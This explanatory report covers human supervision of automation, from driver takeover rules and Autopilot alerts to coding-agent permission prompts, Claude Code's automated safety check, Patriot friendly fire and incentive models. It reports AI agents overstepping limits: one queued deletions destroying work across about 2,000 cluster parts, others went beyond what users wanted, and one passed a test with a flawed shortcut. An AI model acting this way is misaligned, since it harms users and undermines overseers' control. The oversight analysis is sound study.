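### How much notice the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the main international rule on takeover notice. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. These systems may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which usually means slowing to a stop. The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but it can start at once after a severe failure.

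Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues summarise reviews that judged ten seconds adequate but less than seven too short for a fully distracted driver. However, the drivers Merat studied needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily, so a driver who complies with the request by taking over within ten seconds may still be driving badly.

The regulation also sensibly requires the car to switch off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens as soon as it requests a takeover. But the car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, and handheld devices caused the longest delays in the experiments.

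The minimum risk manoeuvre reduces the expected harm from a missed takeover request. The basic formula assigns the full *L* to any failure that the driver misses. At Level 3, a driver who sleeps through a takeover request will usually end up in a stationary car with its hazard lights on. That is dangerous on a motorway, but much less so than a car that carries on with nobody in control. The car must also brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, so the regulation doesn't depend on drivers to handle hazards that appear two seconds ahead.

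Level 2 drivers have no such guarantee, and may get no notice at all.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for testing whether vehicles meet them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on the people who supervise these systems. It also argued that users should not bear responsibility while an automated system is driving.

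### What drivers do during a month with Autopilot

A Level 2 car can fail without warning, so its driver must already be watching the road when it does. Carmakers try to keep drivers watching with attention reminders. The best evidence on how drivers respond to these reminders comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the IIHS and MIT, followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. After an hour and a half of training, each had a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month.

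The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, it added a sound, and then a more insistent one. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or one every three miles or so. In 98% of cases they responded before the first sound. But the pattern changed over the month:

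| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the car did something they disliked. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

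Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond faster, but their evidence is mixed. First-stage alerts became about 0.4 seconds shorter. However, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on it in both the first week and the fourth.

It is unclear whether these drivers became safer. They had more short lapses of attention and fewer long ones, and long ones are more dangerous, but the study didn't measure crashes or attention over whole trips. It also included only 14 drivers, one of whom accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Lockouts became rarer over the month, which suggests that the threat of losing Autopilot works even on persistent offenders, but most of the evidence for this comes from that one driver.

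The study gives stronger evidence that having hands on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. In eight of the nine lockouts where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the alerts began. Drivers stopped 126 alerts with a part of the body other than their hands, such as a knee. At the time, Autopilot didn't use the cars' driver-facing cameras to monitor attention.

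The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, to a message on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time in the seconds before a first-stage alert but only 56% of the time during it. Even a driver who was watching the road could get a reminder that made her look away, if her hands were resting lightly on the wheel.

In the study by Cai and colleagues, participants had no phone or film to occupy them, and the share of time they spent looking outside did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. They looked at the tablet more when the car was driving, but the tablet showed speed limits and upcoming roadworks. By contrast, an earlier study that Cai and colleagues cite found that 41.2% of drivers' gaze was on the road in automated driving, compared with 75.4% in manual driving.

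These results are compatible if automation mainly gives people the chance to do something else. However, the sample was small, and the participants knew that researchers were tracking their eyes. The paper also contradicts itself in places. Its text reports that drivers paid more attention to the speedometer during automated driving, but its figures show about a third as much. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier research on partial automation as similarly mixed, for both mental workload and gaze.

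### Do supervised cars crash less?

Carmakers' strongest argument for supervised systems is that a person and a machine tend to make different mistakes, so each can catch the other's. Tesla supports this with its own crash figures. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.29 million miles in Teslas whose drivers weren't using it.

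The critics' main reply is that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare with or without automation. Suppose, for illustration, that cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that automation changes neither rate. If 95% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, automated cars will crash about once per 3.5 million miles and manual ones about once per 1.3 million. The automated cars will appear 2.7 times safer only because more of their miles are on motorways.

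Road type may not explain all of Tesla's gap, which is about twice as large as the one in this example, but there are other confounders. Drivers tend to switch the automation off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, so the hardest miles count as manual. Tesla also counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another active restraint. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has noted that only about 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

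Insurance data avoid some of these problems. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Automatic emergency braking does prevent them. Studies like these compare cars that have partial automation with cars that don't, whether or not it was on at the time, so drivers can't distort the result by choosing when to use it. But if drivers rarely switch it on, a real benefit could be too diluted to detect. People who pay extra for automation may also differ from those who don't.

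Mueller and colleagues therefore classify partial automation as a convenience feature. Convenience should count as a benefit in the welfare calculation, but it isn't a reason to expect fewer deaths.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, shows how supervision fails. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, either because the data were insufficient or because Autopilot turned out not to be relevant. That left 467:

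- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The 211 collisions are missed failures, the harm people usually have in mind when they worry about inattentive drivers. The 111 accidental switch-offs are closer to mistaken takeovers, because the driver had taken control without realising it and so nobody was steering. They are good evidence that the mistaken-takeover term in the cost formula matters in practice.

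These numbers can't be turned into a crash rate, because they cover only known crashes and have no matching count of miles. NHTSA's wider crash reporting has the same limitation. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and so may look more dangerous. The order also sets a lower severity threshold for reporting crashes of fully automated cars than for those of Level 2 cars.

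The dispute about data reflects a disagreement about how attentive drivers are when they supervise automation. Carmakers who cite the benefit of two sets of eyes assume that the driver is watching the road. Suppose a driver on her own misses one hazard in 1,000, and the automation misses one in 100. If she stays as alert as before and her mistakes are unrelated to the car's, the two together miss only one in 100,000. But if she is on her phone and misses a fifth of the hazards that the car misses, together they miss one in 500, twice as many as she would alone. With these numbers, supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving only if she catches more than nine in ten of the car's mistakes.

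### Driverless robotaxis

The crash record of driverless cars is better, at least for Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. The gap was nearly as large when Waymo was compared with recent cars that had modern safety features. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than for human drivers, over 56.7 million miles.

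Waymo took part in both studies, and it chooses where its cars drive. They drove mostly on city streets, so the results may not hold on motorways. Liability claims leave out crashes for which nobody claimed against Waymo. The injury result rests on only two claims, but human drivers would have been expected to produce about 26 over the same distance, and that gap is too big to put down to luck. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even average drivers would probably have had no fatal crash in 25 million miles.

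The difference between Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates does not show that cars are safer without a supervisor, because the two companies use different technology on different roads and count crashes differently. Waymo's cars carry more sensors and stay within areas that the company has mapped in detail. Removing the driver from a Level 2 car would probably cause many crashes that drivers now prevent. A fair test would run the same system on the same routes with and without a supervisor. Waymo's record does show that a car can have a low crash rate without anyone on board ready to take over.

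### Filling in the cost formula

Crash rates for supervised cars reflect only the failures that remain after the driver has caught some, so they can't be used alone to work out how often the car fails (*p*) or what share of failures the driver catches (*d*). Tesla, for example, reports one crash per 7.08 million miles. We take that figure at face value here and ignore mistaken takeovers. If the car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, drivers must be catching 99.86% of them. If it makes one every million miles, drivers are catching only about 86%. Removing the driver would lead to about 700 times as many crashes in the first case and about seven times as many in the second.

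To separate the two, companies would have to publish how often drivers step in and how many of those interventions prevent a crash. The second number is hard even for the company to get, because someone has to work out what the car would have done without the driver. The same analysis would give the rate of mistaken takeovers (*f*) and the chance that one does harm (*h*), which are both missing from the crash data.

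The costs to the driver are easier to estimate. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, alerts were active for about 18 minutes per 1,000 miles. If a driver's time is worth $20 an hour, those minutes cost about $6, even if every alert took her full attention. Watching the road for 1,000 miles at 60 mph takes almost 17 hours, worth about $333. So the standby cost (*s*) is much larger than the cost of responding to alerts.

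How much that $333 matters depends on the alternative. Supervising the car takes no more of the driver's time than driving it herself, and she may find it more restful. A Level 2 system can therefore be worth having even if it prevents no crashes, provided it doesn't cause any. But compared with a car that needs no driver, supervision costs about 33 cents a mile. If the average crash did $100,000 of harm, even a perfect supervisor would be worth that cost only if the car would crash more than once every 300,000 miles without supervision.

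## Is it safer to approve every action or to watch and step in?

Approving every action is safer if the person checks each request carefully, because an action she rejects does no harm. But it gives her far more decisions to make, and people who review hundreds of similar requests tend to stop reading them. Watching requires fewer decisions, but it works only if she notices the error in time and can repair any damage done before she steps in.

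Coding agents are a good place to compare the two, because the same person can use either arrangement for the same work.

### A worked comparison

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which would do $1,000 of damage. The user's time is worth $60 an hour. Approving an action takes her six seconds, so approving all of them takes 100 minutes and costs $100. If she watches instead, she checks on the agent for a total of 20 minutes, which costs $20. She has a 60% chance of noticing the failure as it happens. If she notices it, she can undo 90% of the damage, so watching prevents 54% of the damage on average.

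| Arrangement | Average damage | Her time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Approving, if she catches 80% of failures | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| Approving, if she catches 14% | $860 | $100 | $960 |
| Watching, if she can undo 90% of the damage | $460 | $20 | $480 |
| Watching, if she can't undo any of it | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |

If she can undo most of the damage, approving is better than watching only if she catches more than 62% of failures. If she can't undo any, watching is a waste of time, and approving is worthwhile as long as she catches more than 10%. The example leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for answers, which also counts against approval.

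A catch rate of 14% may look unrealistically low, but it is roughly what testers achieved in the largest experiment on permission prompts.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks potentially harmful actions in place of the user. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

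Anthropic justifies a change to its own product in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so its figures deserve more scrutiny than independent ones would.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. But people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully they read commands.

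Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts are a burden. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In a separate Anthropic analysis, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. If it asked for approval every two minutes, the average user would face 600 decisions a week.

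Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

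The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic's figures also show that a person would add little to the automated check. The check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, which is below their overall rate, probably because some commands are harder for both people and software to catch.

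The gap is probably too large to be chance, but its size may differ in ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone protecting her company's database, or paid to check carefully, might catch far more. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect who was still working after 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to spot.

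The experiment also counted only missed dangers, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests of auto mode did measure false alarms. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

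In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. She knows what she meant, which is information the software lacks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes themselves.

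Data from real use also favour auto mode, though less convincingly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But these percentages cover only flagged sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of harmful sessions overall. People also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

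None of this directly compares approving with watching. In auto mode, software decides which actions to approve, and the person moves onto the loop, where she can still interrupt. The experiment is good evidence that tired people are bad at approving actions, but it doesn't measure how many errors they would catch by watching.

### Do experienced users watch instead?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode became the default, found that people approve less and interrupt more as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and typically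 lasts about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks experienced users still exercise oversight, but by watching for trouble instead of approving actions. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the change may also come from people finding the settings, since the product started everyone on manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts less weight on the increase, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

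The interruption rate doesn't show how well users are watching, because it leaves out the errors they missed. Many interruptions have nothing to do with preventing harm. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, they fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

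Long turns are more worrying. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Bainbridge thought people could keep their attention on a display where little happens for only half an hour, so some of these users were probably doing something else.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The prompt experiment supports that conclusion, but Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in it. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test and review the work before releasing it. Anthropic says the move from approving to watching may be slower, or look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

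### What a watcher has to be able to see

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that an overseer needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. They find that developers concentrate on intervention, partly because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving users a usable account of what the agent has done.

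Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

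Approving each command might not have caught this, because a command that calculates an average looks harmless. Watching might not have helped either, because agents can produce more text than anyone can follow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them.

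A well-chosen display can make some errors easy to see. In another task, agents had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, he knows at a glance that something has gone wrong. But the same plot can look fine when every label is off by one video frame, which happens if an agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers.

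These are a few cases from one laboratory, where researchers mostly examined the agents' work afterward. They don't show how often oversight fails, or whether Passi and Singh's recommendations would improve oversight. Their advice is still sensible. Developers should show users the few signs that matter for the task instead of a complete log, and employers should give the people responsible enough time to check and the authority to stop the agent.

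### The Patriot friendly-fire incidents

The Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In one case a person had to approve the launch, and in the other the system could fire by itself unless someone stopped it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly had failed without the aircrew knowing. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the Patriot was in a mode that required a human to approve each launch,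 and the operator accepted the computer's classification.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than a driver gets, but they had little information apart from the computer's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence says that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

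After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, describes what happened next. The officer in charge ordered the crews to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But because the system was still in automatic mode, a ready launcher fired by itself, and its missile hit an American F/A-18 fighter.

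An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer could have stepped in, but he had either forgotten or never known what his order would do.

Real targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft during the campaign but only nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Patriot units engaged all nine, at least eight of them successfully. They shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory found that friendly fire made up two of the 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%.

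Requiring more human approval would also have been risky. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The crews didn't fire again during the campaign. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. He thinks a system facing many missiles at once has to run almost by itself.

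Changing the crews' role would not have fixed the underlying faults either. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the computer malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software.

### When each arrangement works better

The answer depends most on whether someone can undo the action. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed work in progress. A person watching could have stopped it only after some of the work was lost. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of the actions its models take for business customers and other developers, although an AI model classified the actions and could see only part of each task. If the estimate is right, a user who had to approve only the irreversible actions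 would review about eight in every 1,000.

Speed can favour either approval or watching. The damage done before a watcher steps in is roughly the damage per second multiplied by her delay. If an agent wrongly deletes ten files a second and she takes 30 seconds to react, she loses 300 files. Approval limits a repeated error to one action at a time. Scharre imagines two drones that mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. If a person approves each target, she can call off the attacks after the first mistake, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. But approval fails if the person has to answer before she can form her own judgment, as in the Tornado case.

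Approval also works better when there are few decisions. A surgeon who approves one operating plan a day can study it, but a programmer facing her 51st approval prompt of the session probably won't read it closely. For long tasks made up of small, reversible steps, she would do better to watch and review the result.

Finally, the choice depends on where the error is visible. Approval suits errors that show in the request itself, such as a command to delete a customer database. If an error emerges as the work goes on, as when an agent repeats the same failed step, watching is the better choice, but only if the display shows the error. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. According to Scharre, a repair tag was hiding one indicator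 light and the other had failed. For an error like the one with the fruit flies, someone has to check the method afterwards.

If an action is irreversible and there is no time to judge it, neither arrangement offers much protection, and it is better to make the failure less likely or limit what the system can do. After the Patriot incidents, the British inquiry said the computer's criteria for recognising a missile should have been much narrower, and the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft. A coding agent can similarly be run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach anything important. However, users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks that need a network connection break the isolation.

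## Why does supervision weaken as the AI gets more reliable?

People catch a smaller share of an AI's mistakes as the mistakes become rarer, for two possible reasons. One is that their attention fades, which is called the vigilance decrement. The other is that they have little reason to pay attention, because a careful check of work that is nearly always right rarely finds a mistake.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Higher pay won't much help someone who can't concentrate, but it might help someone who could concentrate but doesn't think it worth the effort. Both explanations probably play a part, since even highly motivated people lose focus, and the threat of a lockout seemed to make Tesla drivers' long lapses rarer. Economists have recently worked out the second explanation in some detail.

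### How large a bonus makes checking worthwhile?

Suppose a worker gets a bonus *b* whenever the final output is correct, and checking the AI's work costs her *c* in time and effort. If she doesn't check, the output is correct with probability 1−*p*. If she does, she repairs a share *d* of the failures, so the probability rises to 1−*p*(1−*d*). Checking improves her chance of the bonus by *pd*, so it pays her to check only if:

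*b* ≥ *c*/(*pd*)

In this example, a check costs her $1 and she catches 80% of failures.

| AI failure rate | Bonus needed per correct task | Cost of a failure above which the firm gains by paying it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1.56 million |
| 0.01% | $12,500 | about $156 million |

The bonus is expensive because the firm pays it on almost every task. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the firm spends about $1,250 per task to get $1 worth of checking. If the firm could see whether she had checked, it could just pay her $1 for doing so. But the record may look the same whether she studied the document before approving it or only glanced at it.

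A check is worth its cost if a failure does more than $1,250 of harm, the same amount as the bonus. If a failure does between $1,250 and $1.56 million of harm, checking would make people better off overall, but the firm won't pay for it this way. The loss to society is the harm from all the failures that nobody looks for. The bonus doesn't add to that loss, because the worker gains what the firm spends.

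Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same effect in investment. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so her employer has to pay her more to make effort worthwhile.

The formula also implies that small differences in skill can lead to large differences in behaviour. With a bonus of $1,250 and a failure rate of 0.1%, a worker who catches 81% of failures will check everything, and one who catches 79% will check nothing. Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find such jumps in a more general model of workers who choose how much to delegate and verify. They conclude that AI can improve the work of people who verify reliably and degrade the work of others.

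Many workers care about more than money, but the same calculation applies to a worker who checks because she wants to protect customers. If the AI fails once in 1,000 tasks, she has to value preventing a failure at $1,250 for a $1 check to seem worth it. A worker who checks everything out of habit, whatever the odds, would be more likely to keep checking than one who checks out of concern for the result.

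### The contracting paradox and incentive collapse

Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, the firm can't observe people's effort and pays for accuracy, so halving the AI's failure rate doubles the pay needed to keep people checking. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a firm may respond by delaying the new AI, letting it run unchecked and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Each can be rational for the firm even if a person and the AI together would produce the best results.

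*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to other ways of paying for accuracy. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to make and knows how often the AI fails. Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors. The firm sees only whether outputs are correct, and it can't pay her less than zero.

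They prove that the average payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p* if the worker doesn't mind risk and her pay is a simple sum of rewards for correct outputs. They also prove that the payment must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero if her pay depends on her results in any more complicated way, as long as more correct outputs never reduce it.

However, the second result guarantees only slow growth. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the minimum is proportional to the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it only doubles when the failure rate falls a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%. The result therefore shows that the cost has no ceiling, but not that a firm will be unable to afford it at the failure rates it is likely to meet.

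A firm can do much better by rewarding whole batches of work. Suppose the worker in the example gets $2,217 if all 1,000 tasks in a batch are correct and nothing otherwise. At a failure rate of 0.1%, she has an 82% chance of being paid if she checks everything and a 37% chance if she checks nothing. Checking everything therefore raises her expected pay by $1,000, which is what the checks cost her. The firm pays an average of about $1.82 per task instead of $1,250.

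With batches, the firm has to find out whether every output was correct, and about one careful worker in five gets no bonus. A worker who learns early that an error has slipped through has no reason to check the rest of the batch. The cost also rises as the AI improves, to about $13 per task at a failure rate of 0.01%. Batches of 10,000 would bring it down to $1.82, but at a minute per check, a worker would wait 167 working hours for each bonus.

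The assumption that pay can't fall below zero also matters. If the firm could fine her $1,250 for each error she let through, she would expect to pay only 25 cents in fines per task, and she would accept the work for about $1.25. But few people would take a job where one oversight could cost them $1,250, let alone the $12,500 needed at a failure rate of 0.01%. Legal liability can act like such a fine, but it has the same problem if the worker can't pay.

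### When workers misjudge the AI

Workers in these models know exactly how often the AI fails. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) examine what happens when workers don't know the exact failure rate.

In their model, a worker has a fixed number of hours, *T*. Each project takes her *t*₀ hours to set up and *t* hours to review. The AI fails with probability *p*, and her review repairs a failure with probability 1−*e*^(−*t*). The number of successful projects is therefore:

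(1 − *pe*^(−*t*)) × *T*/(*t* + *t*₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If she judges the AI's reliability correctly, she reviews less as it improves, and the number of successful projects never falls. If *p* is at most 1/(1+*t*₀), she should stop reviewing altogether.

Problems arise if she overestimates how quickly larger AI systems become more capable. In the invented example below, she has 1,000 hours, set-up takes an hour, and an hour of review repairs 63% of failures. Her overestimate leads her to expect a 50% success rate from an AI that succeeds 25% of the time.

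| AI's real success rate | Success rate she believes | Successes if she judged correctly | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 318 | 318 |
| 10% | 22% | 334 | 329 |
| 25% | 50% | 369 | 250 |
| 50% | 81% | 500 | 500 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 25%, she stops reviewing, and her output falls below what she achieved without any AI. Qi and Wang prove that this scaling paradox occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough.

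The dip ends once the AI succeeds half the time, because not reviewing is then the right choice in this example and her mistake does no damage. The threshold is so low because a failed project in the model does no harm beyond the missing success. If each failure did 99 times as much harm as a success did good, she should review until the AI failed no more than 0.5% of the time, but with the same mistaken belief she would stop when it still failed 11% of the time. The paradox can therefore affect quite reliable systems if their failures are serious.

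Workers who underestimate the AI do less damage. They review too much and finish fewer projects, but their output still rises as the AI improves. A slight underestimate can increase the firm's profit. The firm pays for the AI on every project, so it wants fewer projects with more review than the worker would choose.

Qi and Wang doubt that people will correct these beliefs with experience, because new versions of the AI arrive every few months and someone who overrides the AI often never learns whether it was right. They suggest that firms correct workers' beliefs directly or charge workers for part of the AI's cost. They derive their results mathematically, though, and don't measure how far off real workers' beliefs are.

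### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on this problem. His theory is that people work hard only when the AI leaves them unsure. Suppose a recruiter always decides correctly if she makes an effort, but finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, effort adds 25 points, so she makes it and is always right. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, effort adds only 15 points, so she follows the AI and is wrong 15% of the time. The better AI makes her less accurate but slightly better off, because she values the effort she saves more than the accuracy she loses.

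To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform. Each judged whether 44 applicants for a software job were good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

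Recruiters practiced on the first 12 applications, with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
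| Accuracy score out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference too large to be chance. But recruiters with the 85% AI weren't much quicker than those with no AI. The result is better described as the worse AI slowing people down than as the better one making them less attentive. Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the results, since accuracy was no lower in the second half of the task.

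The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the accuracy score, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, was clearer but only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

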